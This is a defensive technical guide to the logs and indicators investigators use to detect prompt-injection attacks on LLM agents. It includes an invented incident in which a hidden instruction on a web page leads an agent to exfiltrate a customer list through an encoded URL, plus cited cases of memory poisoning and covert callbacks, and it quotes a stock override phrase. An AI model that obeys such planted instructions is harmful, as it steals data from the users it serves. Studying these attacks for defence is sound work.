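# Log sources and indicators of compromise for attacks on LLM agents

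## How an injected instruction becomes an action, and which records it leaves

In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as searching, reading files or sending messages, and software carries them out. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, so anyone who can write to one of those sources can try to plant an instruction in it. An agent that follows the instruction acts with its owner's accounts and permissions. The evidence of such an attack is spread across logs that different systems keep for different purposes, so an investigator has to combine them.

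### The agent loop

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the design that most agents share into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that passes text between the two. The loop begins when the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call, including system instructions, user messages, retrieved content and earlier tool results. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to perform a named action with given arguments, such as "fetch this web address". The software performs the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer. A session is one user's request and all the model calls, retrievals and actions that follow from it.

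Content that the agent retrieves early in a session usually stays in the context for every later model call, so a planted instruction can take effect several steps after the agent read it. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into file operations and network connections. That software can log each action it takes.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an attacker telling a model in chat to ignore its earlier instructions, enter "debug mode" and reveal its hidden rules. In indirect injection, the text is in content the agent retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated indirect injection against Bing's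 GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines, and showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other services.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no access to the system, but this data now works as an instruction.

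The post attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data as one stream of text, from which they predict what comes next. A database engine, by contrast, can receive data through a separate channel that it never interprets as commands. Developers can label untrusted text and train models to give it less weight, which lowers the success rate of attacks but doesn't create a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

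*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) separates the parties more formally. A user sets a legitimate task $G_u$, and the agent working on it consults external content $X_e$. The attacker controls part of that content, $M_a \subset X_e$, and need not own the whole source. A real supplier's web page can therefore contain a planted sentence among accurate prices and opening hours, so a source's good reputation does not show that all its content is safe.

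The agent also has to retrieve the injected text before it can act on it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for testing what happens after retrieval while leaving open whether a natural query would have retrieved the malicious document. In an investigation, finding a poisoned page on the open web likewise proves little about a particular session until a record shows that the page entered the agent's context.

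### An invented incident

Suppose that a company runs an agent for its accounts department, and that the following happens within fourteen seconds. The company and the attack are fictional. Four kinds of record can come out of it:

- The inference log holds what went to the model and what the model returned. The application can write it, as can the model provider or an LLM gateway, a server between the two that forwards model calls.
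- The retrieved-context log shows which outside content entered the context, from where, when and in what exact form.
- The tool log lists the tool calls that the software executed, with their arguments and results.
- The proxy log comes from the server through which the organisation's outbound web requests pass. That server is separate from the LLM gateway.

| Time | Event | Logs that can record it |
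|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's open invoices | Inference |
| 10:00:03 | The agent reads an invoice file (R1) | Inference, tool, retrieved-context |
| 10:00:06 | The agent reads the supplier's web page (R2), which contains a hidden instruction | Inference, tool, retrieved-context, proxy |
| 10:00:10 | The agent reads an internal customer list (R3) | Inference, tool, retrieved-context |
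| 10:00:14 | The agent requests a URL at collect.example.net that carries encoded customer data | Inference, tool, proxy |

The software calls the model repeatedly between these events. If the agent makes one tool call at a time, the first model call contains only the system instructions and the user's request, and the model outputs a tool call to read the invoice file. The second model call adds R1, and the model outputs a tool call to read the supplier's page. The third adds R2, and the model outputs a tool call to read the customer list. Reading R3 is therefore the earliest action that the hidden instruction can have influenced, because the two earlier reads happened before the model received the instruction.

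By the fourth call, the context contains both the hidden instruction and the customer data. The model returns a tool call whose argument is a web address with the data encoded in it. Any tool that fetches web pages can send data this way, without an upload function, because the server receives the requested address. This is exfiltration, sending private data to a destination its owner did not approve. The agent may then write a good summary of the invoices, leaving the user no reason to report a problem.

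The proxy log would hold two entries for the agent, at 10:00:06 and 10:00:14. Both would be ordinary requests for web pages, and an analyst could not tell from their form that one was research and the other theft. R1 and R3 came from internal storage, so they would not appear in the proxy log.

### Why the usual logs look normal

The accounts agent's activity shows none of the usual signs of an intrusion, such as a stolen password, an unfamiliar program or a connection from a strange machine. The agent logged in under its own account, which has permission to read the customer list. It ran on a machine that the company allows to browse the web, and the same process fetched the supplier's page and made the request eight seconds later, at 10:00:14. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that such incidents can resemble ordinary data breaches but differ in trigger and evidence, and that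 the evidence can disappear if nobody planned to collect prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources.

Whether an action is harmless or malicious depends on the request that prompted it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of writing to the file where Linux keeps its scheduled jobs. The same applies to reading a customer list. If the user had asked for a mailing to customers, reading R3 would have been part of the task.

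Zheng and colleagues argue that monitoring tools have tended to record either the text an agent handles or the system activity that follows. Application-level tools record prompts and tool calls but can't follow the activity once a command starts other programs, while operating-system tools record every file and connection without the text that led to them. Their system, AgentSight, collects both. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to copy the text of model calls at the point of encryption and to log what the agent's processes do.

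The AgentSight paper describes a test of the tool on an attack similar to the invented one. A coding agent was told to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to a collection server, using a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model reviewed the result and concluded that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. The test suggests that the combined record can be enough to recognise an attack, but it was one staged case, and the paper reports no rate of false alarms.

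An action is harder to link to the model response that led to it when the action happens much later. AgentSight makes this link partly by timing, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and follows only the agent's own processes and their descendants. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that installs an hourly job which opens a connection to the attacker. The system's scheduler runs the job long after the agent has exited, so neither timing nor process ancestry links the connection to the session. Their tool labels the files an agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens or executes them. In their case study, the tool traced the connection to the model call that led to it, but they have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or miss a link.

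The accounts incident is easier because everything happens in one session. But a busy company may have dozens of sessions running at 10:00:14, and clock times alone will not separate them. A trace identifier helps because the software copies it into every record of one session, so an investigator can join those records. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists such an identifier among the essential attributes.

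### What each log can settle

An investigator of the accounts incident would want to know what the user asked for, what the agent read, what it did and where the data went. The answers are spread across different logs, none of which contains all of them.

| Log | Questions it can settle | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference log | What did the user ask? What text did the model receive at each call, and which tool call did it return? | Did the software carry out the tool call? Which source supplied a passage, if the application added it without a label? |
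| Retrieved-context log | Which outside content entered the context, from where and when? Did R2 contain the hidden instruction at 10:00:06? | Which action did the model choose next? Did the passage influence it? |
| Tool log | Which actions did the software perform, with which arguments and results? | Did the user ask for them? What did other programs do afterwards? |
| Proxy log | Which outside hosts did the agent's machine contact, and when? | Which session and which content lay behind a request? What data did it carry, if encryption hid the full address? |

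The entries assume complete logs. An inference log that stores only token counts, or a tool log without arguments, settles much less.

The tool log omits the user's request, which is kept in another record, and this is easy to overlook because the log reads like a full account of events. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, examined saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one run, the agent read a bill that named a recipient's account number, and its next action submitted a transfer to that number. The tool log establishes that the number was in the bill before the transfer. It cannot establish whether the user had also given the number, which may determine whether the transfer was authorised. Any explanation the agent wrote for the transfer is evidence of what it wrote, but does not show what caused the action.

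The raw output in the inference log has to be kept from the original session because, as CoSAI points out in its framework, a model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice from the same input. CoSAI also asks for the logs of outside components, such as web servers and databases. In the accounts incident, the log of the file server that holds the customer list might independently confirm that the agent read R3 at 10:00:10.

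CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies in May 2026. Under the guidance, operators should monitor all of an agent's operations, including tool calls, memory and decisions, not just its inputs and outputs, according to TechInformed.

Together, the four logs can show that the hidden instruction was in the context before the model requested the customer list. This is strong circumstantial evidence that R2 caused the request to collect.example.net, but proving it requires a separate test.

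### Indicators of compromise and how they age

To find an attack like this among thousands of harmless sessions, a defender can search for indicators of compromise. These are observable traces that make it more likely that an attack occurred, such as a domain, a text pattern or an unexpected action. A match is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that even a connection to a known attack server does not guarantee a problem, because the server may be a hijacked machine that still does legitimate work.

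The document arranges indicators in a "Pyramid of Pain" by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes, short values that software computes from a file's exact content, are at the bottom because changing one character of a file gives it a new hash. IP addresses, domain names, and traces that an attack leaves on networks and machines are above them. Getting a new domain takes slightly more effort than changing a hash. The attacker's tools and methods are at the top, and a new method may mean planning a new attack.

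In the accounts incident, the indicators at the bottom of the pyramid look weak. A hash of the supplier's page would stop matching as soon as the attacker reworded the hidden instruction or the supplier updated a price. The domain collect.example.net is useful only until the attacker registers another. Fixed phrases are also weak indicators because, as David C observes, there are endless ways to reword an injection. A more durable indicator is the sequence of actions, in which an agent with a question about a supplier reads a customer list and then contacts an unfamiliar host. An attacker who wants customer data can easily change the wording and the destination, but still has to make the agent read the data and send it somewhere.

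More durable indicators are less precise. A match on a malicious file's hash identifies that file almost beyond doubt, while an odd sequence of actions may just come from a user's odd request. Paine and colleagues say the exact trade-off still needs research. They wrote about malware and network intrusions, so applying the trade-off to agents is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Fixed indicators are still useful. Attackers do not always change them, and a defender who learns of a bad domain today can search last month's proxy logs for it in minutes. To recognise the sequence of actions, a defender needs to see the user's request, the agent's reads and the outbound connection together, so a company that kept only proxy logs can search for the domain and little else.

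## Recording what the model received and produced

In the accounts incident, the user's request and the hidden instruction both passed through the model as text, so an investigator can compare them in the inference log, but only if the log includes that text. Much logging software omits it by default, and the remaining fields can still look like a full record.

### What the record of a model call should contain

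A useful record covers a single model call and includes the full context the software sent, the model's raw output with any tool calls, the model version and settings, the system prompt version, token counts, the time, the user's identity and a trace identifier. The accounts incident would produce at least four of these records, one for each tool call the model returned, and a fifth if the agent then writes its summary.

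In each of these records, the hidden instruction arrived in the result of a tool call, so a log that stores only user messages would not contain it.

Each message also needs its role, a label that marks it as system instructions, user input, earlier model output or a tool result. The role lets an investigator see that the instruction to read the customer list came from a tool result rather than the user. Some applications paste retrieved text into the user's message, which makes the role misleading. The investigator then needs a retrieved-context log to tell direct from indirect injection.

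CoSAI's incident response framework lists twelve attributes for detecting and investigating attacks on AI systems in general. Some help much more than others with injection.

| CoSAI attribute | Use in investigating an injection |
|---|---|
| prompt_text | Shows whether the hidden instruction reached the model, if it covers the whole context |
| completion_text | Preserves the raw output, which a repeated call may not reproduce |
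| tool_calls | Shows which actions the model requested after reading the instruction |
| retrieved_docs | Points to the source of the instruction |
| identity | Shows who made the request and whose permissions the agent used |
| timestamp | Puts the reads and actions in order |
| trace_id/session_id | Joins the record to the tool and proxy logs |
| model_name/version | Lets an investigator repeat the call on the same model |
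| token_usage | Can reveal that text is missing from the log |
| latency_ms | Little use, since slow responses have many ordinary causes |
| confidence_score | Little use, and often unavailable |
| drift_metrics | Little use for one session, since drift appears over many calls |

The confidence score is poorly suited to language models. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for recording model calls, has no field for one. Some models return the probability of each word they produce, but that measures how predictable the text was, and a model that follows a clear malicious instruction may produce a very predictable tool call. CoSAI suggests that very low scores can point to adversarial influence and unusually high ones to evasion, so analysts have no obvious threshold to use.

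Token counts can show that a log is incomplete. CoSAI's framework does not mention this use, and associates unusual counts with scraping and attempts to exhaust a service. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the input grows from 47 tokens in the first model call to 97 in the second because the software has added the tool call and its result. If a record reports 5,000 input tokens but holds only two sentences of text, the log is missing most of the context. The token count never matches the logged text exactly, since descriptions of the available tools usually count as input too.

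The attribute list has no entry for the system prompt version or the model settings, although CoSAI asks for both elsewhere in the framework. Developers edit the system prompt, so an investigator needs the version to know which wording was in use at the time of the call. The investigator also needs the settings to repeat the call. Temperature controls how random the output is, and a seed, where the provider offers one, makes the same result more likely.

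A record should hold both the name of the model requested and the name of the model that responded, because an application may request "gpt-4" and receive an answer from "gpt-4-0613", a specific release. Many providers also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a logging library may record OpenAI as the provider when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the server address and the name of the responding model to identify the actual provider.

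### Capture in the application, at the gateway or at the provider

A company can record model calls in the application, at an LLM gateway or at the model provider. The text may be the same at all three points, but the metadata available to log with it differs.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The user, the source of each retrieved passage, the model calls and the execution of tools | Programs that nobody instrumented, and details of tools that the provider runs |
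| LLM gateway | Every model call sent through it, from any program | Calls that go around it, and most of what happens on the agent's machine |
| Provider | The text that reached the model, the exact model version and any tools the provider runs | Usually the individual user, the source of a passage and whether the customer's software carried out a tool call |

The application can record the most detail because it assembles the context. When the accounts agent fetches the supplier's page, its software has the page's address and can attach it to the text before sending both to the log. But developers have to add instrumentation, which is code that emits a record of each operation. This can be easy for a common client library. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, from the database vendor Greptime, gives a one-line setup for OpenAI's Python library.

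Agent frameworks are harder to instrument because engineers have to find suitable points to attach the code, map the framework's operations to standard fields, test the result and repair it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial work for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

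A gateway avoids most of that work. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product, in public preview, that logs any model call passing through it. The client needs only a new address, so the gateway also covers scheduled jobs, notebooks and scripts that nobody instrumented. For calls to outside tools that pass through it, the gateway records the identity behind the call and whether the call succeeded, failed or broke a policy. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but any gateway that sits between the programs and the model can log calls without instrumenting each program.

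In the accounts incident, if the agent read the invoice file directly from internal storage, the gateway would record the model's request for the file and, in the next call, the file's text, but not the read itself. It would also not record calls from a program that holds its own provider key and calls the model directly, so a company that relies on a gateway should block the direct route.

If a gateway removes or rewrites text on its way to the model, the application's record will be wrong about what the model received, but the provider's log can show it. However, the provider often sees only the company's account, not the employee who made the request. CoSAI assigns incident detection to the organisations that use a model, so a company should not assume that its provider is keeping the evidence.

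The application is the best primary source for an incident like the invented example, because it can connect R2's text to the supplier's page. A gateway log is a good second record. It covers programs that people have forgotten about, and it is kept outside the agent's machine, so permission to edit files on that machine doesn't let a hijacked agent change the log.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

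OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its semantic conventions standardize the names and meanings of fields, so an investigator can use the same query on records from different programs. The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, retrievals, tool executions and whole agent runs.

The basic record is a span, which describes one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Spans from the same piece of work share a trace ID, which can identify a session only if the developer wraps the session in a parent span. Without one, each model call may start its own trace, and the accounts incident would be split across unrelated traces. A conversation ID can help link them, although one conversation may contain several sessions.

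Four attributes hold the text that went into and came out of a model call:

- `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the messages sent to the model, in order and with their roles.
- `gen_ai.output.messages` holds what the model returned, including tool calls.
- `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds system instructions that the application sent separately from the messages.
- `gen_ai.tool.definitions` holds the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

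System instructions can appear in two of these attributes. In one of OpenTelemetry's examples, the message list contains a system message describing the model as helpful and a user's request for a joke, while a separate instruction forbids jokes. The model refuses, and an investigator who read only the message list would not see why. Tool definitions are also worth checking because the model receives them as text, and the description of a tool from an outside supplier may contain an injected instruction.

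Each tool call also has an identifier that appears in both the model's output and the span for the tool's execution, so an investigator can match a request to the action that followed without relying on timestamps.

#### Why the text is missing by default

All four attributes are optional, and the OpenTelemetry conventions advise instrumentation not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the operator opts in. The text is often large and sensitive, so storing it can be expensive, may fall under privacy rules, and exposes user data to engineers who only need to know whether a service is running. This default is sensible for monitoring speed and cost, but it leaves out most of the evidence of an injection.

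With capture off, the first span in the weather example records the model's name, its settings, the token counts and a finish reason of "tool_calls". The tool's span adds the tool's name, `get_weather`. Neither span includes the city. In the accounts incident, turning capture off would leave a record of successful model calls and tool executions, without the hidden instruction or the address at collect.example.net.

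The conventions offer two ways to keep the text. An application can write it directly onto the span, which suits test systems and other cases where the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or high volume, the conventions recommend storing the text separately and recording a reference to it on the span, so that access to the two stores can differ. Greptime says most teams end up with separate storage in production, but gives no figures. It also says many instrumentation libraries control capture with the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, so an investigator can check its value early on.

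Turning capture on does not guarantee an exact copy. The conventions allow libraries to filter or truncate messages, and a storage system may impose its own size limit, so a hidden instruction near the end of a long web page could be cut off. Custom upload code may also change the text first, for example to remove personal data, and the span may then record the changed version.

Another weakness of separate storage is that monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. The conventions recommend uploading the text whether or not the system keeps the span, which helps preserve evidence, but a reference stored only on a discarded span is lost. There is also no common format for these references yet. A company should therefore save the trace ID and the time with the text.

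#### Version and stability

OpenTelemetry formed its working group on generative AI in April 2024, at first to cover calls from applications to models. According to Greptime, early versions of the conventions recorded each chat message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 grouped the messages into the attributes described above. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, and version 1.40 added a span for retrievals.

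The conventions then moved to their own repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created on 5 May 2026. OpenTelemetry's former main page for them, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, is now only a notice of the move. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to version 1.42.0 of the core conventions in June. In the new repository, the conventions were still labelled "Development" and had no official release by 21 August 2026, so field names can still change.

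Under the conventions, existing libraries should keep producing the format of version 1.36 or earlier until an operator chooses the newer one. Two programs in the same company can therefore record the same kind of call under different field names. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss records that use the older `gen_ai.system`, so an empty result might only mean that the software still uses the older format. Investigators should note the convention version of each source before they search it.

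### One record from the accounts incident

The third model call is the most informative place to start, because it is the first with the supplier's page in its context. The table below shows how an application with content capture turned on might record that call, using invented values and shortened message text.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Start time | 10:00:07 |
| Trace ID | 4c1d…e9 |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | example-model |
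| `gen_ai.response.model` | example-model-2026-08 |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | 0.2 |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 5,140 |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 24 |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | tool_calls |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Instructions for the accounts agent |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The user's request to summarise open invoices, then two tool calls with their results: R1, and R2 with hidden text telling the agent to send the customer list to collect.example.net |
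| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Tool call `call_03`: read the customer list |
| `company.user_id` | j.moreau |
| `company.system_prompt_version` | 14 |

The company defined the last two fields itself. The OpenTelemetry attributes for a model call don't include a user identity or a system prompt version, so developers have to add them.

This record alone shows that the user asked about invoices, that a tool result contained a hidden instruction to retrieve customer data, and that the model then requested that data. To confirm that the software read the file, an analyst would look for `call_03` in the tool log.

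Without content capture, the three fields for instructions and messages would be empty. The remaining values would describe a successful model call that ended in a tool call, just like the harmless model call before it.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, a log without the text

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the widely deployed assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, has an audit log that holds metadata but not the text of conversations. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system writes a record whenever a user interacts with Copilot, provided the organisation has auditing enabled. The record identifies the user, the time and the application, and lists the resources Copilot accessed.

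The `Messages` field lists the prompt and the responses by identifier and marks which one is the prompt. A prompt also has a `JailbreakDetected` flag, which is true if a detector found an attempt to bypass the model's rules. The field doesn't store the text of the messages. In the sample records in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, a message consists of a long number and a true-or-false value. An investigator has to get the text from a separate store of conversations, using the message and thread identifiers to search it. Before an incident, a company should find out which of its Microsoft tools gives access to that store, who may use it and how long the text stays there.

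`AccessedResources` is more useful for indirect injection. For each file, email or other resource, it can give:

- the name, address and identifier
- the action, such as read or modify, and whether it succeeded
- the sensitivity label
- any policy that blocked or restricted access
- `XPIADetected`, a flag for a cross-prompt injection attack, which is Microsoft's term for injection through content

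`XPIADetected` applies to a particular resource, so a true value identifies a document the investigator should inspect. A false value means only that the detector did not find an attack. The older schema in the *Copilot interaction events overview* has neither flag, so their absence from an old export is not a negative result.

The list of accessed resources may also leave out the document a user had open. In one sample record, from a Word session, the `AccessedResources` list is empty, but the `Contexts` field includes the name of an open file, AboutElephants.docx. An investigator looking for the source of an instruction should check both fields. Web searches appear in a third field, `AISystemPlugin`, with the value `BingWebSearch`, which shows that Copilot used the public web but not which pages it used.

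If the accounts agent had been a Copilot application, the audit record could have shown the user, the invoice file, and the customer list with its sensitivity label. An investigator could then tell that a request had touched customer data. They would still need the prompt to find out whether the user had asked for that data, and the supplier's page as it was at 10:00:06 to find the hidden instruction.

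Snowflake's gateway can store prompts and responses with the metadata and restrict the full contents to approved roles. An analyst with an approved role could read the instruction and the model's response together. The gateway also accepts calls from coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and records the client version and session for each request. It cannot track the programs that a coding agent's commands start on a developer's own machine.

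### Choosing between metadata and full text

Microsoft has published a playbook for investigators built around its telemetry, which it calls "metadata-first." Investigators start with who used the system, when, and which services were involved, then look at the resources the system accessed, and then at detection alerts. This is a sound order for narrowing thousands of sessions to a few, and metadata is cheap enough to store for all of them. But the remaining sessions are harder to investigate with metadata, because an injection consists of text and metadata cannot show what instructions the text contained.

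Keeping the text of every call also costs more than it first appears to, because each call repeats what came before. If a session has $n$ calls and each adds $k$ tokens to the context, storing the full context every time takes

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. A session of 50 calls that adds 2,000 tokens each time would produce 2.55 million stored tokens, from only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. A company can avoid most of this by storing each message once and giving every call an ordered list of message identifiers. The list has to reflect what the software actually sent, since some agents shorten or summarise old messages to save space.

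A reasonable arrangement is to keep metadata for every session, and to keep full text, in restricted storage, only for agents that can both read private data and contact outside servers, as the accounts agent can. An agent that only answers questions from public manuals gives an attacker much less to steal, so not having its full text would matter less. How long to keep the text and who may read it depend partly on privacy law.

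A full-text log preserves any hidden instructions the model received. If an analyst asks a language model to summarize the log, those instructions enter that model's context too. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. A model that reviews these logs should have no access to the network or to customer data.

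## Recording retrieved content and tool calls

The inference log of the accounts incident can contain the hidden instruction word for word without showing where it came from. The instruction reached the model inside a tool result, which may not identify the source page, file or email. The retrieved-context log records that source, and the tool log records what the software did next.

### Why an address is not enough

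Suppose the company had logged only the address of the supplier's page and the time of the visit. An investigator opens the page two days later and finds only prices and opening hours. The attacker may have deleted the instruction, or the supplier may have unknowingly removed it by replacing the page during routine maintenance.

The server may also have sent the agent a different page from the one other visitors received at the time. A web server receives each visitor's network address and a header that identifies the visitor's software, and it can use either to decide what to send. An attacker who controls the server can send the malicious instruction to agents and a clean page to everyone else.

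Even a perfect copy of the page may not show what the model received, because software usually strips out the layout and may split a long document into pieces and pass on only a few. If the software left out the piece containing the instruction, the instruction can't have influenced the model.

The log therefore has to keep the delivered text itself, with enough detail to find the source again.

| Field | What it contributes |
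|---|---|
| Exact text delivered | The words the model received, including any instruction |
| Hash | A check that a stored copy has not changed |
| Source address | The place to look for the original, including the final address after any redirect |
| Fetch time | The moment to look for in the proxy log or the source's own log |
| Document version | The edit to examine, where the source keeps versions |
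| Position in the context | The model calls that included the passage, and the message it was in |
| Channel | The route by which the text arrived, such as web fetch, email or memory |

An agent may fetch content well before the session. If it reads a copy cached that morning, the proxy log has no entry at 10:00:06, so the agent's log should record when the content was delivered as well as when it was fetched. A passage's position in the context shows which model calls it can have influenced, directly or through what the model wrote in response. Agents may drop old text, so the log should also record when a passage left the context.

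Software should hash the delivered text before anything redacts or reformats it, because even one extra space changes the hash. A second hash, of the raw page or file, is useful if the supplier later provides a backup.

*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes keeping less. Its ledger stores the type of source, a trust score and a small hash of the content, so that it doesn't hold sensitive text verbatim. That may be enough for a system that filters content as it arrives, but an investigator needs the text itself. The hash of R2 can confirm that a copy is genuine, but the hidden instruction can't be recovered from it. A company can instead keep the text in restricted storage, as it does for model calls, and put only the hash in the widely readable log.

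### What to save for each channel

#### Document search

Many agents search a company's documents through an index that stores them in pieces of a few hundred words. The software sends a query, receives a ranked list of pieces and inserts the top few into the context. The log should keep the query, the ranked list and the inserted pieces.

The log should record the search query, because the model often writes it and it can differ from the user's question. The log should also include the ranked list of results, to distinguish documents that the search found from those that the model received. A poisoned document in ninth place had no effect if the software inserted only the first five. For each inserted piece, the log should record the document's version and where the piece starts and ends, because a rebuilt index may split the same document at different points.

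OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include a field for the data source, but it identifies a whole collection or website, so the application has to add anything more specific, such as the document or page retrieved.

#### Web fetch

For a web page, the log should keep both the raw page and the extracted text. If the attacker wrote the instruction in white letters on a white background, the raw page shows how it was hidden from human readers, and the extracted text shows that it was still there after conversion. Some pages use scripts to add their content after loading. The raw page may then contain almost none of the text, so the log should also keep the page as it stood after the scripts ran.

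The headers the agent sent are also worth keeping, with passwords and access tokens removed. An investigator can use them to repeat the request as the same kind of visitor, which may bring back a page that the server hides from browsers.

#### Email and files

An email often contains plain-text and formatted versions of the same message, and an attacker can put a malicious instruction in only one of them, so the log should keep the raw message. It should also record the message's identifier, the sender, the results of any sender identity checks, and each attachment as a separate item. A long thread may quote people other than the sender, so the sender's name alone is not enough to identify who wrote a passage.

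For files, the log should record the path, the version, the last editor and how the text was extracted, because text can come from comments, hidden spreadsheet rows or images read by optical character recognition (OCR). In the accounts incident, the version number of R1 would let the company check who edited the invoice file before the agent read it.

#### Other tool results

Database rows, calendar entries and command output can contain text that outsiders wrote. Software often truncates a long result, or uses a second model to summarise it, before the main model receives it. In those cases the log should keep both the original and the version that went into the context, because a summary may have dropped an injected instruction or reworded it so that a search for the original wording would miss it.

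### Messages under the Model Context Protocol

In MCP, the agent's application is the client, and the servers provide tools and documents. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) reports that data leaks have already happened in deployments of MCP and agents.

The client requests a list of tools from a server, and the tool descriptions usually go into the model's context. The July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), allows a server to vary this list according to the permissions that accompany each request. Two employees may therefore receive different descriptions from the same server, and a copy the company saved at installation may match neither. The client should save the list it received, along with a hash of the list and the identity used for the request.

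Under the specification, servers should also return tools in the same order while the set of tools is unchanged. If a server does this, a new hash indicates a real change in the list. Servers don't have to comply, so sorting the list before hashing it is safer.

Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), clients should log tool use for audit and validate results before passing them to the model. They should also give the model the text of tool errors so that it can correct its next attempt. An attacker who controls a server can therefore also reach the model through error messages, which a log of only successful results would miss.

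Sending the trace identifier with each call makes it easier to match the client's records with the server's. Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, gives the agreed location for the identifier as the `traceparent` field inside the request's `_meta` field. Several products already follow this convention, and Cole warns that using different field names would break the link between records. A hostile server can ignore the identifier or falsify its log, so the client's record should be the main one.

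OpenTelemetry also has a standard field for an MCP session identifier. Like a conversation ID, a session identifier may cover several user requests, so it can't replace the trace identifier.

### Stored memory

Some agents save notes, such as a user's preferences or the outcome of a task, for later sessions. A hidden instruction from a page can get into these notes and take effect in one of those sessions, even if the agent doesn't open that page again.

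Suppose R2 had also included an instruction for the accounts agent to remember that customer lists should go to collect.example.net. A week later, an employee asks for a list of customers, and the agent retrieves the note and sends the data out again. The proxy log for that day shows no visit to the supplier's page, and the retrieved-context log contains only a memory item that looks like a company rule.

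In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced a similar attack on OpenClaw, an agent program, with GPT-5 as the model. The attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it as a user preference, later retrieved it, and passed the command to a tool, which deleted the workspace. The researchers started their audit from the tool call, found the same command in the retrieved memory, and traced that memory back to the attacker's input.

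An investigator can only repeat this if the agent logged where the memory came from when it wrote it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, recommend saving these details with each memory:

- the type of source and the evidence behind the memory
- the time and the agent that wrote it
- any transformation, such as a summary or an inference
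- the agent's confidence in it
- later updates

A company should also record the trace identifier of the session that wrote the memory. The record of the transformation matters because an agent may compress a whole page into one sentence in its own words. In the extended accounts incident, a text search for R2's wording might not find the note.

Each retrieval also needs a record of the query that prompted it, the items returned and the actions that followed. If the company later finds that a memory is poisoned, it can look up the sessions that used it. All the memory systems in the survey had at least partial support for tracing writes and retrievals, but none fully supported handling conflicts between memories or checking memories against evidence. Some security tools did better by tracking influence from outside the memory system, but their results do not persist after the session.

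### How to log a tool call

The tool log should record every call the model requested, including those that failed or were refused by the software. A refused call can be the only trace of an unsuccessful attack. The last call in the accounts incident might produce this record.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace ID | 4c1d…e9 |
| Call ID | `call_04` |
| Time | 10:00:14 |
| Tool name | `fetch_page` |
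| Arguments | The full address at collect.example.net, including the encoded data |
| Result | Success, empty page |
| Approval | Automatic, under a standing rule for page fetches |
| Calling identity | User j.moreau, through the accounts agent's service account |

The arguments are the most valuable field here because they contain the stolen data. Some software fills in or changes arguments after the model returns them, so the tool log should record the values the tool received. The inference log already has the values the model produced.

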